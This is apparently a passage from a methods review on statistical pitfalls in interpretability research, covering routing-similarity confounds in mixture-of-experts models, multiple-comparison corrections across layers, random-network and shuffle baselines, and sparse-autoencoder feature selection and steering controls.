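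Noise lowers the cosine similarity. Two prompts with identical true frequencies have an average similarity, by the formula for random routing, of 0.53 with 8 tokens each, 0.82 with 32 and 0.95 with 128. A category with short answers would therefore seem less consistent than one with long answers. Correlation between tokens reduces the effective number of tokens, which lowers all these values.

Differences in prompt length can also make similarity higher within categories than across them. If one category has 8-token signatures and another has 128-token signatures, the average similarity is 0.74 within categories and 0.71 across them, even though the routing is the same. Given enough prompts, this gap would be significant under the label shuffle, because signatures with different amounts of noise are not exchangeable. Using the same number of tokens from every prompt would prevent this.

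Length probably explains little of Avinash's result. The model generated 32 tokens for every prompt, and average similarity within categories ranged only from 0.83 to 0.85. The recordings also include the prompt's tokens, and it is unclear from the paper whether the signatures include them. With more than about 40 tokens, random routing would produce a similarity above 0.84, but the simulated baseline was lower, which suggests that the signatures contain mainly the generated tokens.

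### Task, wording or format

Routing patterns contain a good deal of information about the text, though Avinash calls the classifier's accuracy striking because the classifier receives only these patterns and not the text itself. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) reports that in a model's first layer, routing similarity was 0.83 between identical tokens and about 0.09 between different ones. According to *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), indentation tokens in code always go to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers. A classifier could use such tokens to separate Python functions from stories without any information about the kind of reasoning involved.

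Vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain the whole result. Avinash found the weakest separation in the early layers, where token identity has the most influence, and the strongest around layer 13 of 16, though picking the strongest of many layers can exaggerate the separation. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) describes a more direct test, which compares the experts a model uses when it generates the same token in different contexts. At the marker that ends an answer, the routing still distinguished ten mathematics problems, with less than 5 percent overlap between them. Routing therefore depends on the preceding text as well as the token, but it may be responding to the format of that text.

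Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain why routing alone cannot show what the categories have in common. The router only multiplies a token's activations by a matrix, so tokens with similar activations must receive similar scores, whatever makes them similar. Wang et al. found that, in five models, texts with more similar average activations also had more similar expert frequencies, again measured by cosine similarity. Different activations can also lead to the same experts, which contradicts Avinash's proposition that routing must differ between tasks whenever the activations do.

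The result also depends on which tokens are counted. Wang and colleagues found that the later layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read an exam question and a passage about Wimbledon. The patterns diverged once the model began answering the question. Removing the chat template weakened the initial similarity. Researchers who count only prompt tokens could therefore miss differences that appear in the answers, and those who count answer tokens could mistake an effect of format for an effect of the task.

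A classifier trained only on the suspected confound can show how much of a result that confound might explain. Schnorrenberg and colleagues did this with slide size, which depended on how the tissue had been collected. Their classifier distinguished tumor, inflammation and healthy tissue with an accuracy of 0.782, almost the same as the best image model's 0.798 and far above the 0.33 expected by chance. For three types of glioma, a kind of brain tumor, its accuracy was only 0.36, while the image models reached 0.44 to 0.58. Slide size could therefore account for most of the image models' accuracy on the first task but not on the second.

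For OLMoE, the equivalent would be a classifier trained on word counts from the same prompts and answers. If it also reached about 92 percent, the signatures would be little evidence of anything beyond wording. A stronger test would vary task and format separately, for example by asking for both mathematical and factual answers as a single plain sentence, then training the classifier on one format and testing it on another. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues) uses this kind of control for word meaning. Besides comparing sentences that share a word, it replaces one word in a sentence with a similar or dissimilar one and keeps the rest fixed.

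Format and topic also differ in how much their routing affects the output. Avinash did not intervene on the experts and makes no causal claim. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) reports experiments that forced tokens through chosen sets of experts across several layers. Forcing a route associated with a format, such as the colon in a clock time, changed the text the model wrote. Forcing a route associated with a topic, such as religion or money, made words about that topic more probable but left the generated text largely unchanged.

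## A randomly initialized BERT: searching layer by layer

A valid test at the 5 percent level gives a false positive in one out of twenty comparisons between identical conditions. Researchers who compare activations usually test every layer, and often many directions or features within each layer, so they should expect some false positives even if each test is valid. Neuroscientists have this problem on a larger scale, because they divide a brain scan into thousands of small volumes, called voxels, and test each one.

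### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and compared the signal during the photographs with that during rest. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 were significant at p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. About eight would pass this cutoff by chance. The analysis treated successive scans as independent, which may have made some p-values too small and could explain part of the excess. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant voxels, even at a lenient level of 0.25.

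Corrections of this kind were already standard in brain-imaging software, but many researchers left them out. In an article about the salmon, Bennett and colleagues counted 67 uncorrected studies among 260 published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008. At one conference poster session, 33 of 42 researchers had not corrected their results.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment with BERT, an early language model. The network was untrained, with random weights, so it had learned nothing about sentiment. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens in a sentence. They then extracted each layer's principal components, the directions in which these averages vary most, and correlated each one with whether the review was positive or negative. The correlation reached p < 0.05 for several combinations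 of layer and component.

The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests and do not expect these correlations to remain significant with it. With 300 sentences, a correlation of only 0.11 is enough for p < 0.05, but it explains about 1 percent of the variance. Testing ten components in each of 12 layers would produce about six significant pairs by chance. A correction for all 120 tests would raise the required correlation to about 0.20.

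In the same untrained network, a probe (a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations) predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance, and such a correction would not remove this result. Unlike the photographs, which could not affect the salmon's brain, the words of a review do affect an untrained network. The list of numbers for each token may be random, but "terrible" gets the same list every time, so a probe can use it to recognize the word. The activations for positive and negative reviews therefore do differ, but training did not cause the difference.

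### Correcting for 16 layers

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive across all the tests. When there are no real differences, this rate is 1 − 0.95ᵐ for m independent tests at the 5 percent level, or 56 percent for 16 layers. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If a method keeps the false discovery rate at 5 percent, a researcher who reports 20 significant results should expect at most about one to be false. When there are no real differences, the two rates are equal, because any significant result is then false.

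In an invented example, a researcher compares OLMoE's activations for honest and deceptive answers at each of its 16 layers. Seven layers have p-values below 0.05. The table lists these p-values from smallest to largest, along with the cutoffs for three common multiple-comparison corrections.

| Layer | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0004 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
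| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0063 |
| 8 | 0.0034 | 0.0031 | 0.0036 | 0.0094 |
| 11 | 0.0130 | 0.0031 | 0.0038 | 0.0125 |
| 7 | 0.0140 | 0.0031 | 0.0042 | 0.0156 |
| 12 | 0.0310 | 0.0031 | 0.0045 | 0.0188 |
| 3 | 0.0470 | 0.0031 | 0.0050 | 0.0219 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which leaves layers 9 and 10 significant. It keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5 percent regardless of how the tests depend on each other.

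Holm's method gives the same guarantee but finds more. It takes the p-values from smallest to largest, compares each with 0.05 divided by the number of tests remaining, and stops at the first one above that threshold. This is safe because if layer 9 really differs, only the other 15 layers can produce a false positive. If it doesn't, layer 9 is already a false positive, and more of them would not break the guarantee, which only limits the chance of at least one. Here the method adds layer 8 and stops at layer 11.

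The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with a cutoff of 0.05 × i/16, finds the largest i whose p-value is at or below its cutoff, and declares that layer and all those above it in the table significant. Here the fifth passes, so the method selects five layers, including layer 11, which misses its own cutoff. The method is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version that allows any dependence divides the cutoffs by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/16 = 3.38 and would select only layer 9.

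A claim that a particular layer differs requires controlling the family-wise error rate, but a list of layers for further experiments can include a few false positives.

Researchers also have to decide which tests to count. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared four groups of proteins inside a model that predicts protein structure. Before seeing the results, they chose to correct for all 18 comparisons. Holm's method raised one p-value from 0.026 to 0.23. Had they counted only the comparisons that looked promising, the correction would have been too weak. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA*, a guide to large brain-imaging studies, recommends counting different measurements and hypotheses as well as different locations. By that standard, calculating JSD, entropy and cosine similarity in 16 layers makes 48 tests.

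None of these methods fixes p-values that are wrong to begin with. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) compared content words with function words in every layer, using 1,000 shuffles per layer, and corrected for the number of layers with the Benjamini-Hochberg method. But the shuffles reassigned the labels of individual tokens, which can make the p-values too small.

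### One shuffle for every layer

Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary when the tests are strongly correlated. This is usually the case for a model's layers, because each layer only updates the activations it receives. The maximum statistic, a permutation method, takes the correlation into account:

1. Shuffle the prompts' condition labels once.
2. Recalculate the measure in every layer, using the same shuffled labels.
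3. Keep only the largest value.
4. Repeat this B times.
5. For each layer, count how many of these largest values are at least as high as the layer's real value. If the count is b, the corrected p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

*Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on a method for analyzing the brain's wiring, explains why this works. At least one false positive occurs exactly when the largest value exceeds the cutoff. So if the largest shuffled value exceeds the cutoff 5 percent of the time, the family-wise error rate is 5 percent.

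If the 16 layers were exact copies, the largest value would equal the value in any single layer, and each layer could keep the ordinary cutoff of p < 0.05. If they were independent, the cutoff would be 0.0032, about the same as Bonferroni's. With four independent groups of four identical layers, the cutoff would be 0.0127, so layer 8 in the example would pass, although it fails Bonferroni. Every shuffle preserves the correlation between layers, so the researcher does not have to estimate it.

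The measure must be on a comparable scale in every layer. *GLOW* (2026), a method for finding brain regions related to a trait, adjusts for region size because otherwise the largest value would nearly always come from the sizes that fit noise most easily. The same problem arises with layers, since *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the width of the null distribution varies with depth, and in opposite directions in different models.

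Suppose the shuffled JSD averages 0.01 in the early layers and 0.03 in the middle ones, where neighboring tokens share more experts. A real JSD of 0.025 in an early layer might be far above every shuffled value there. But the largest shuffled value across layers would nearly always come from a middle layer and exceed 0.025, so the test would miss the difference. One solution is to subtract the mean of each layer's shuffled values and divide by their standard deviation before taking the maximum. Another is to convert the values to p-values and keep the smallest.

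The same shuffle can also be applied to several measures at once. *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2016) uses synchronized permutations to combine images of different resolutions with data collected outside the scanner.

Ignoring the search can also distort comparisons between models. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, neural networks represent data more similarly as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. Researchers often measure how similar two networks are by comparing every layer of one with every layer of the other and reporting the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. If the scores were independent noise, the highest would average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for the smaller models and 3.2 for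 the larger ones, so the larger models would seem more alike.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for this with the maximum statistic, and also corrected for a separate bias that grows with the number of activations per token. Most of the apparent convergence on global measures of similarity then disappeared, but networks still agreed on which items are each other's nearest neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also uses the maximum statistic, applying each shuffle to all layers before taking the maximum.

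### One hundred untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests whether the network's training explains what a probe can read by replacing the network instead of shuffling the labels. The researchers trained probes on each layer of a trained 12-layer BERT. They gave the network new random weights 100 times and trained the same probes on each version. They calculated each layer's p-value as in a permutation test, with the random networks in place of the shuffles.

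In a sentiment test on 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks. This result does not rule out a contribution from training, and the trained model's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers.

The test on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, used 500 sentences. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and their lead over the random networks was much smaller than their lead over a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves and remains after processing by random layers.

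In a third experiment, the researchers randomized the layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, but kept its trained token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. Probes then predicted each place's latitude and longitude from the model's representation of its name. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38 percent. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random versions. The trained layers therefore preserve or add geographic information, but the experiment does not test how the embeddings acquired theirs.

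With 100 random networks, no p-value can be below 1/101 = 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers requires a p-value of at most 0.0042, so no layer could pass, however large its advantage. The test would need at least 239 random networks, or 319 for a model with 16 layers. The significant results for parts of speech therefore cannot have been Bonferroni-corrected over all 12 layers.

Other corrections need fewer random networks. With the Benjamini-Hochberg method, three layers with p-values of 0.0099 would be significant, because the cutoff for the third-smallest p-value is 0.0125. The maximum statistic needs no more networks than a single test, because each random network already has all 12 layers. A researcher can standardize the scores within each layer and keep the highest one from each network.

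The same limit applies to label shuffles. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes to predict how a 70-billion-parameter model would respond to a prompt. From layer 16 onward, accuracy was higher with the real labels than in any of the 200 shuffles, which gives p = 0.005. If the study probed every fourth layer from 0 to 76, as its layer numbers suggest, a Bonferroni correction would require p ≤ 0.0025, and none of the 20 layers would pass. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg method, the 16 layers with p = 0.005 would pass, because their cutoff would be 0.04.

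Shuffling the labels tests whether activations differ between conditions, and randomizing the network tests whether training is responsible. A difference can pass the shuffling test and still not come from training, as the sentiment probes suggest. Gopinath and colleagues found something similar in routing, where the output of an untrained router already varied with the kind of word.

Randomizing the network cannot replace the label shuffle, because it keeps the same prompts with the same labels every time. Suppose a small sample of deceptive prompts happens to mention money more often than the honest ones. A trained network may be more sensitive to this topic than the random networks, so its probe would score higher even if deception had no effect on the activations. Shuffling the labels accounts for such chance imbalances, because the shuffled groups also differ in topic by chance.

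Comparing a trained network with just one random network is not enough. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, compared six models of electrical brain activity with untrained versions of themselves. Averaged over three runs, the untrained versions of three models did at least as well as the trained ones at recognizing sleep stages, and three did so at recognizing emotions. But the scores of two random versions of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115, so a small advantage over one random network could easily disappear with another.

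*From Behavior to Mechanism* uses a different control for what a probe can learn from the prompts alone: it trains the same kind of probe on a much smaller model (1 billion parameters) that did not produce the responses. That probe's accuracy, averaged over the response types, was 0.72, compared with a peak of 0.87 for the large model. Much of the large model's apparent signal is therefore available from the prompt. The rest may come from the behavior, or from the larger model's more detailed processing of the same text.

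### Where a difference begins

Researchers often report the first layer where two conditions differ, because the model may start to process them differently there. To avoid relying on one noisy layer, they may require several consecutive layers to exceed their cutoffs. The salmon study found activity in a dead fish despite a similar rule, which counted only clusters of at least three voxels.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues tested such rules on Boltz-1, a protein model with 48 layers. Their probes identified the parts of each protein that form a pocket where other molecules bind. They shuffled these labels within each protein 100 times and used each shuffle in all 48 layers to produce a complete curve. Then they compared each shuffled curve with 5 percent cutoffs based on the other 99 and recorded how often the shuffled curves appeared to have a starting point, or onset. The ranges cover the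 four groups of proteins.

| Consecutive layers required | Shuffled curves with a false onset |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68–71% |
| 2 | 22–32% |
| 3 | 12–17% |
| 4 | 5–9% |
| 5 | 4–7% |

If the 48 layers were independent, the chance of an error in at least one layer would be about 91 percent, and the chance of errors in three consecutive layers would be about 0.5 percent. Correlation between neighboring layers lowers the chance of at least one error, because the 48 layers are equivalent to only about 23 independent ones. But it makes runs of three errors more than 20 times as common, because an error in one layer tends to continue in the next.

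A separate shuffle for each layer would remove this correlation and make the three-layer rule seem safe. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* shuffles separately for each layer. This is adequate for judging a single layer, but it can't be used to estimate how often chance produces a run of layers or a high maximum.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues also simulated data with a known onset. They created 65 layers with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbors and added a weak signal from layer 20 onward. The three-layer rule placed the onset at layer 1, 19 layers too early, while a five-layer rule correctly placed it at layer 20. When they resampled the data to measure the uncertainty, every sample had an onset, and only the width of the interval, which ran from layer 0 to layer 22, indicated that the estimate was unreliable.

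The rate of false onsets depends on the number of layers and on how strongly they are correlated, so five layers will not be the right number for every model. Researchers therefore need to apply their complete rule to shuffled curves from their own model.

Comparing onsets between behaviors is harder still, because a weak difference crosses the cutoff later than a strong one even if both begin in the same layer. If harmful and benign prompts seem to diverge at layer 5, and honest and deceptive answers only at layer 12, the second difference may just be weaker. In the protein study, all four groups exceeded their cutoffs from the first layer on, so their onsets could not differ. The researchers had planned a second measure for this case, the first layer to reach 90 percent of the total rise in the probe's score. This measure does not use a cutoff, but it depends on the probe's highest score,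 which is noisy.

### Reporting the best layer

Choosing the layer with the largest difference favors layers where chance happened to add to the result. Suppose probes in 16 layers all have a true accuracy of 70 percent, and a researcher tests them on 200 prompts. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would average 75.7 percent. The probes use the same prompts, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the best layer would average 72.6 percent. For 16 equally good layers, the general formula is

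overstatement ≈ 1.77 × standard error × √(1 − correlation)

Correcting for multiple tests limits the number of false positives but does not remove the inflation in the effects that researchers select, as Bennett and colleagues point out in their journal article. Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the layer with one set of prompts and measuring the difference with another. The second set then involves only one test, so its p-value does not need correcting for the number of layers.

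Two recent studies of language models found that selecting the best layer had a small effect on scores. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) divided its test words into three groups and chose the layer for each group by its accuracy on the other two. The best of 12 layers was 0.001 to 0.019 more accurate than the layer chosen this way, depending on the task. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a layer fixed in advance with the best one. When it used separate data for selecting probe directions and for reporting scores, the two layers' scores differed by at most 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose among 32 layers using only the training data and accounted for paired prompts when dividing those data, so the choice could not bias the scores on its evaluation sets.

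Jeon and colleagues found a larger effect in models of brain activity. Across 36 combinations of model, benchmark and trained or random weights, the best layer on the test data scored an average of 0.034 higher, and at most 0.191 higher, than the layer they chose using separate validation data. In nine combinations, a middle layer seemed better than the final layer when they chose it using the test data, but worse when they chose it using the validation data. The effect is probably larger than in the language-model studies because one of the three benchmarks tested the models on only four people and another on only two.

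The gap of 0.034 is not all overstatement, because a layer that works well for the people in the validation data may do poorly for others. For one model, the chosen layer scored 0.139 below the final layer on the test data. Testing the chosen layer on separate data gives a fair estimate of its performance but does not guarantee that it is the best layer. In another case, two runs of the same comparison chose different layers because the validation scores were nearly tied, and the measured advantage of training was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other.

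Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that when probes are almost perfect in several layers, the "best" layer depends on how the researcher breaks ties. The best layer for a probe may also not be the one that matters most to the model's output. When Jiang removed every direction from which a linear probe could read a variable, such as the depth of nested brackets, two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 percent of their accuracy on their task. They lost less than 3 percent when the same number of random directions was removed. In every pretrained model in the study, removing only the single direction that the probe had found did the most damage several layers before the layer where the variable was most readable.

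## Sparse-autoencoder features: testing the largest of thousands

Searching a model's layers takes a few dozen tests, but searching the features of a sparse autoencoder takes tens of thousands. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of one layer. It rewrites each activation as a sum of features, each with a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the token. Training keeps most strengths at zero, so few features are active at once. Features often correspond to something recognizable, such as a word, a grammatical pattern or a topic.

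To find features related to a behavior, researchers usually compare each feature's average strength in two sets of text and examine the features that differ most. For instance, *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) selects the two features in each layer that differ most between truthful and deceptive inputs.

### How large chance differences get

If an autoencoder has 32,000 features and none of them differs between two conditions, about 1,600 will still have p-values below 0.05. If the features are also independent and roughly normally distributed, the largest difference averages 4.3 standard errors. With 50 prompts per condition, this is a Cohen's d of about 0.9, conventionally a large effect, and with 200 it is still 0.44.

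The features chosen in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* separate truthful from deceptive inputs almost completely. Chance rarely produces such clean separation in a large sample, but some separation is guaranteed if the same inputs are used to select the features and to plot them.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies Holm's method to all 24,576 features of an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, so the strongest feature needs a p-value below 0.000002 to count as significant. The paper uses this method instead of controlling the false discovery rate because a person interprets each significant feature afterward.

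*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the false discovery rate with artificial copies of the features, called knockoffs. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real features but add no information about the labels, which are the sentiment of film reviews. A classifier is trained on both, and each feature's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A feature unrelated to sentiment is equally likely to score above or below zero, so the number of large negative scores is an estimate of how many large positive scores are due to chance. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features and selected 129 at a false discovery rate of 10 percent, which means that at most 11 features had negative scores at least as large as the cutoff for selection.

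Selecting features by their scores guarantees a gap between the scores of selected and rejected features, so the d of 1.79 that Enkhbayar also cites is weak evidence of a clear separation. Taking the top quarter of purely random, normally distributed scores would give a d of about 2.7. The test may also have missed weak relationships, so its result doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the 383 rejected features are noise. The guarantee is only approximate here because the knockoffs assume normally distributed features, and real features are often zero.

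### 4,000 answers and 200 shuffles

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied the narrow vocabulary that small chat models use when asked about themselves. They had Qwen3-1.7B generate 100 answers to each of 20 introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical prompts about subjects such as recipes and car repair. Eight words, including "consciousness" and "reality", were common in the introspective answers and almost absent from the practical ones. The three resulting groups were 1,633 introspective answers with at least one of these words, 367 introspective answers with none, and 1,994 practical answers with none.

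They then averaged each of about 32,000 features over each answer. In each of 200 shuffles, they reassigned the answers at random to groups of the same sizes and recorded the largest difference between the first and third groups across all features. Using this maximum statistic accounts for having searched all the features. The largest shuffled difference averaged 1.43, and 95 percent of the values lay between 0.60 and 3.34. With the real labels, the largest difference was 31.55, which no shuffle reached, so p = 1/201 ≈ 0.005. Testing each feature separately with a Bonferroni correction would have taken about 640,000 shuffles.

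The feature with the largest difference ranks 15th on the score that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen use to choose features for further study. Their top-ranked feature, which they label "philosophy of mind", has a difference of 11.87. At most about five shuffles produced a difference above 3.34, so the top-ranked feature's corrected p-value is no higher than 0.03.

The shuffles moved individual answers, although the unit of analysis is the prompt, so the published null distribution is too narrow. For example, suppose a feature has a strength of 30 in every answer to one prompt about tomato soup and zero in all other answers. Shuffling answers spreads the soup answers over all the groups and typically produces a difference of about 0.16, whereas shuffling whole prompts between two groups of 20 would always produce a difference of 1.5. If answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.25, the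 values in the null distribution would be about five times as large, with an average near 7 and an upper end near 17. The observed 31.55 would still be well above that.

Sampling noise is therefore an unlikely explanation, but recipes and reflections on consciousness would probably activate different features anyway. The 367 introspective answers without the eight words are a closer comparison. The ranking score includes them, but the shuffle test does not. Even a comparison with these answers favors features that respond to the eight words themselves, because those words define the groups.

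### Raw or standardized differences

The ranking score standardizes each feature's difference by subtracting the average difference over all features and dividing by the standard deviation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that a test based on standardized differences gave higher values for random labels than for real ones. With real labels, many features differ between the groups, so the standard deviation is large. Shuffling the labels leaves only noise, so the differences are divided by a much smaller number. For example, if the standard deviation were 0.5 with the real labels and 0.02 after shuffling, dividing by it would turn the real maximum of 31.55 into about 63 and the shuffled maximum of 1.43 into about 72.

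The standardized test would still have the correct false-positive rate, but it would miss an obvious difference because it measures how far the top feature stands out from the other features, not whether the groups differ. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore used raw differences for the test.

Comparing raw differences favors features with large strengths. A feature with a strength of 0.5 in every introspective answer and zero in every practical one would separate the groups perfectly, yet its difference would be below the average shuffled maximum. As with layers, dividing each feature's difference by the standard deviation of its own shuffled differences puts all features on the same scale. Because this divisor is the same for real and shuffled labels, it also avoids the problem with the standardized test.

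A significant feature may also fail to rank first when researchers repeat the experiment. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites a study in which 146 features passed Holm's correction. The strongest had a d of 2.93, but it ranked first in only one of five runs with different random seeds.

### Labels and causal effects

A large and repeatable difference may still come from wording. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected the 100 features with the highest d between reasoning and other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few words or phrases associated with each feature into non-reasoning text activated 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the combination. These shares may be somewhat too high, because they judged each feature by the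 insertion method with the strongest effect. For each remaining feature, they used a language model to write non-reasoning text that activated it and to paraphrase reasoning text so that it became inactive. No feature met all their criteria for representing reasoning.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested their labels by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. Subtracting the "philosophy of mind" direction cut the share of introspective answers with philosophical words from 93 to 9 percent. Adding it put such words into 53 to 73 percent of answers about recipes, engines and tires. The label therefore predicts at least part of this feature's effect.

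Another feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active in statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts". Adding its direction reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 87.5 to 34.4 percent, the opposite of the expected effect, and Qwen wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. However, 84 of the 96 answers were too repetitive to pass a check for varied wording.

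The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B. Subtracting the direction of a similar feature reduced disclaimers from 97 to 61 percent, as expected from its label, but it also raised the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" from 6 to 100 percent. The answers remained as varied as usual. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that a label based on the most active examples describes when a feature is active but may not describe what it does. They do not estimate how often labels fail in this way. A search of Qwen's top 50 features found one more candidate, which turned out to be repetitive text.

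*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often simpler labels match a feature's effect on predictions. The researchers labeled each feature in two small Pythia models with the next token that was most overrepresented when the feature was active. They then removed the feature on separate text and checked whether predictions of that token worsened more than other predictions. This happened for 45 percent of 405 strongly associated features, but for only 0.5 percent of control features that were about equally active and had other labels. A strong association is therefore useful evidence of a specific effect but does not guarantee one.

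*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared two ways to predict the effect of removing a feature. Predictions based on how the feature and the model's output vary together across prompts had the right sign in 17 to 35 percent of cases. Predictions based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the activations, had the right sign in 91 to 97 percent. The first method probably gets the sign right less than half the time because it uses only the last token, so it predicts no effect for a feature that is never active there.

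### When one dimension dominates the baseline

Some studies build their baseline from random directions instead of shuffled labels. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes how such a baseline failed in research on refusal and moral judgment. One test checked whether the direction that distinguishes refusing from complying lies within a three-dimensional space of moral content, by measuring the fraction of the direction's length that remains after projecting it onto that space.

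The random directions had the same covariance as the activations, so they varied most where the activations did. Matching the covariance is usually sensible, but one dimension held 59 percent of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, and one held 32 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. The random directions therefore mostly point along the dominant dimension in each model, which makes them nearly parallel.

If the variance were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, 95 percent of random pairs would have a cosine similarity below 0.03, ignoring the sign. The actual 95th percentile was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama. Since the highest possible value is 1, hardly any real similarity could exceed this baseline. Two moral directions in Qwen had a similarity of 0.90, which is far above 0.03 but below the matched baseline of 0.995. Neither comparison is informative, because the dominant dimension largely determines the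 similarities measured in the model.

The projection test failed the same way in Qwen, where the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.92. In Llama that percentile was only 0.36, presumably because the moral space contains little of the dominant dimension.

The participation ratio shows how severe the problem is. It estimates the effective number of dimensions from the variances λᵢ along the principal components:

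participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

It was 1.0 in Qwen and 1.5 in Llama, compared with 43 in OLMo-3-7B. A value of 1.0 means that nearly all the variance lies along one direction. Qwen's largest dimension holds only 59 percent of the variance, so if both figures describe the same activations, other dimensions must vary with it.

Reblitz-Richardson recommends dividing each dimension by its standard deviation and repeating the analysis. This raised the participation ratio to 39 in Qwen and 89 in Llama. In OLMo, where no dimension dominates, rescaling did not change the conclusions, as expected. A second check removes every dimension with more than 5 percent of the variance.

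The two checks can give conflicting results. The refusal direction's projection onto the moral space was 0.20 after standardizing, above the 0.10 for control directions, but 0.21 after removing the dominant dimensions, below the controls' 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson advises measuring at another token position or with another prompt format in such cases, because standardizing can also remove real structure.

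Researchers need to check each model and position separately. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no more than 40 in Llama-3-8B. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.99 between random pairs in its multilingual models.

### Known positives and known negatives

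As a positive control, a case where the effect is known to exist, Reblitz-Richardson projected moral directions onto a space built from other moral directions, at the token where OLMo is about to answer. The results, 0.40 to 0.47, were below the random baseline of 0.557. The test failed to detect moral content in moral directions, so it cannot show that a refusal direction lacks such content. No single dimension was responsible for the low scores, and standardizing barely helped. The activations at that token have only about 15 effective dimensions, so even random directions overlap substantially with a three-dimensional space.

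Negative controls matter for interventions too. In an earlier experiment, steering Llama along a "harmfulness" direction switched 23 percent of its replies between complying and refusing. Reblitz-Richardson later steered along 20 random directions of the same length. The 95th percentile of their switch rates was 61 percent at half strength and 83 percent at full strength, while the harmfulness direction switched no replies. The share of switched replies was therefore not evidence of an effect specific to the harmfulness direction.

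*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses autoencoders left partly random as a negative control. Classifiers using the five best features from these autoencoders scored only 3 to 8 percent below those using features from fully trained ones. Good classification is therefore weak evidence that training found meaningful features.

*SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for analyzing DNA and RNA sequences, runs its whole feature search on both a negative and a positive control. The negative control uses shuffled labels. A search that always returns the top 20 features will still return 20, so it is more useful to check whether two halves of the data produce the same features. The positive control uses artificial labels generated from five real features, which the search should rank at the top. If the search misses those five, its failure to find features related to the real labels is weak evidence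 that none exist.

The causal test in the Pythia experiment included positive controls, in which the researchers removed directions chosen for their influence on the prediction of a particular token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90 percent of these directions, so its failure to support most of the feature labels there is some evidence against those labels. In the larger model, removing the directions often had the wrong relative effect, so a feature that failed the test may still have had the effect its label describes.

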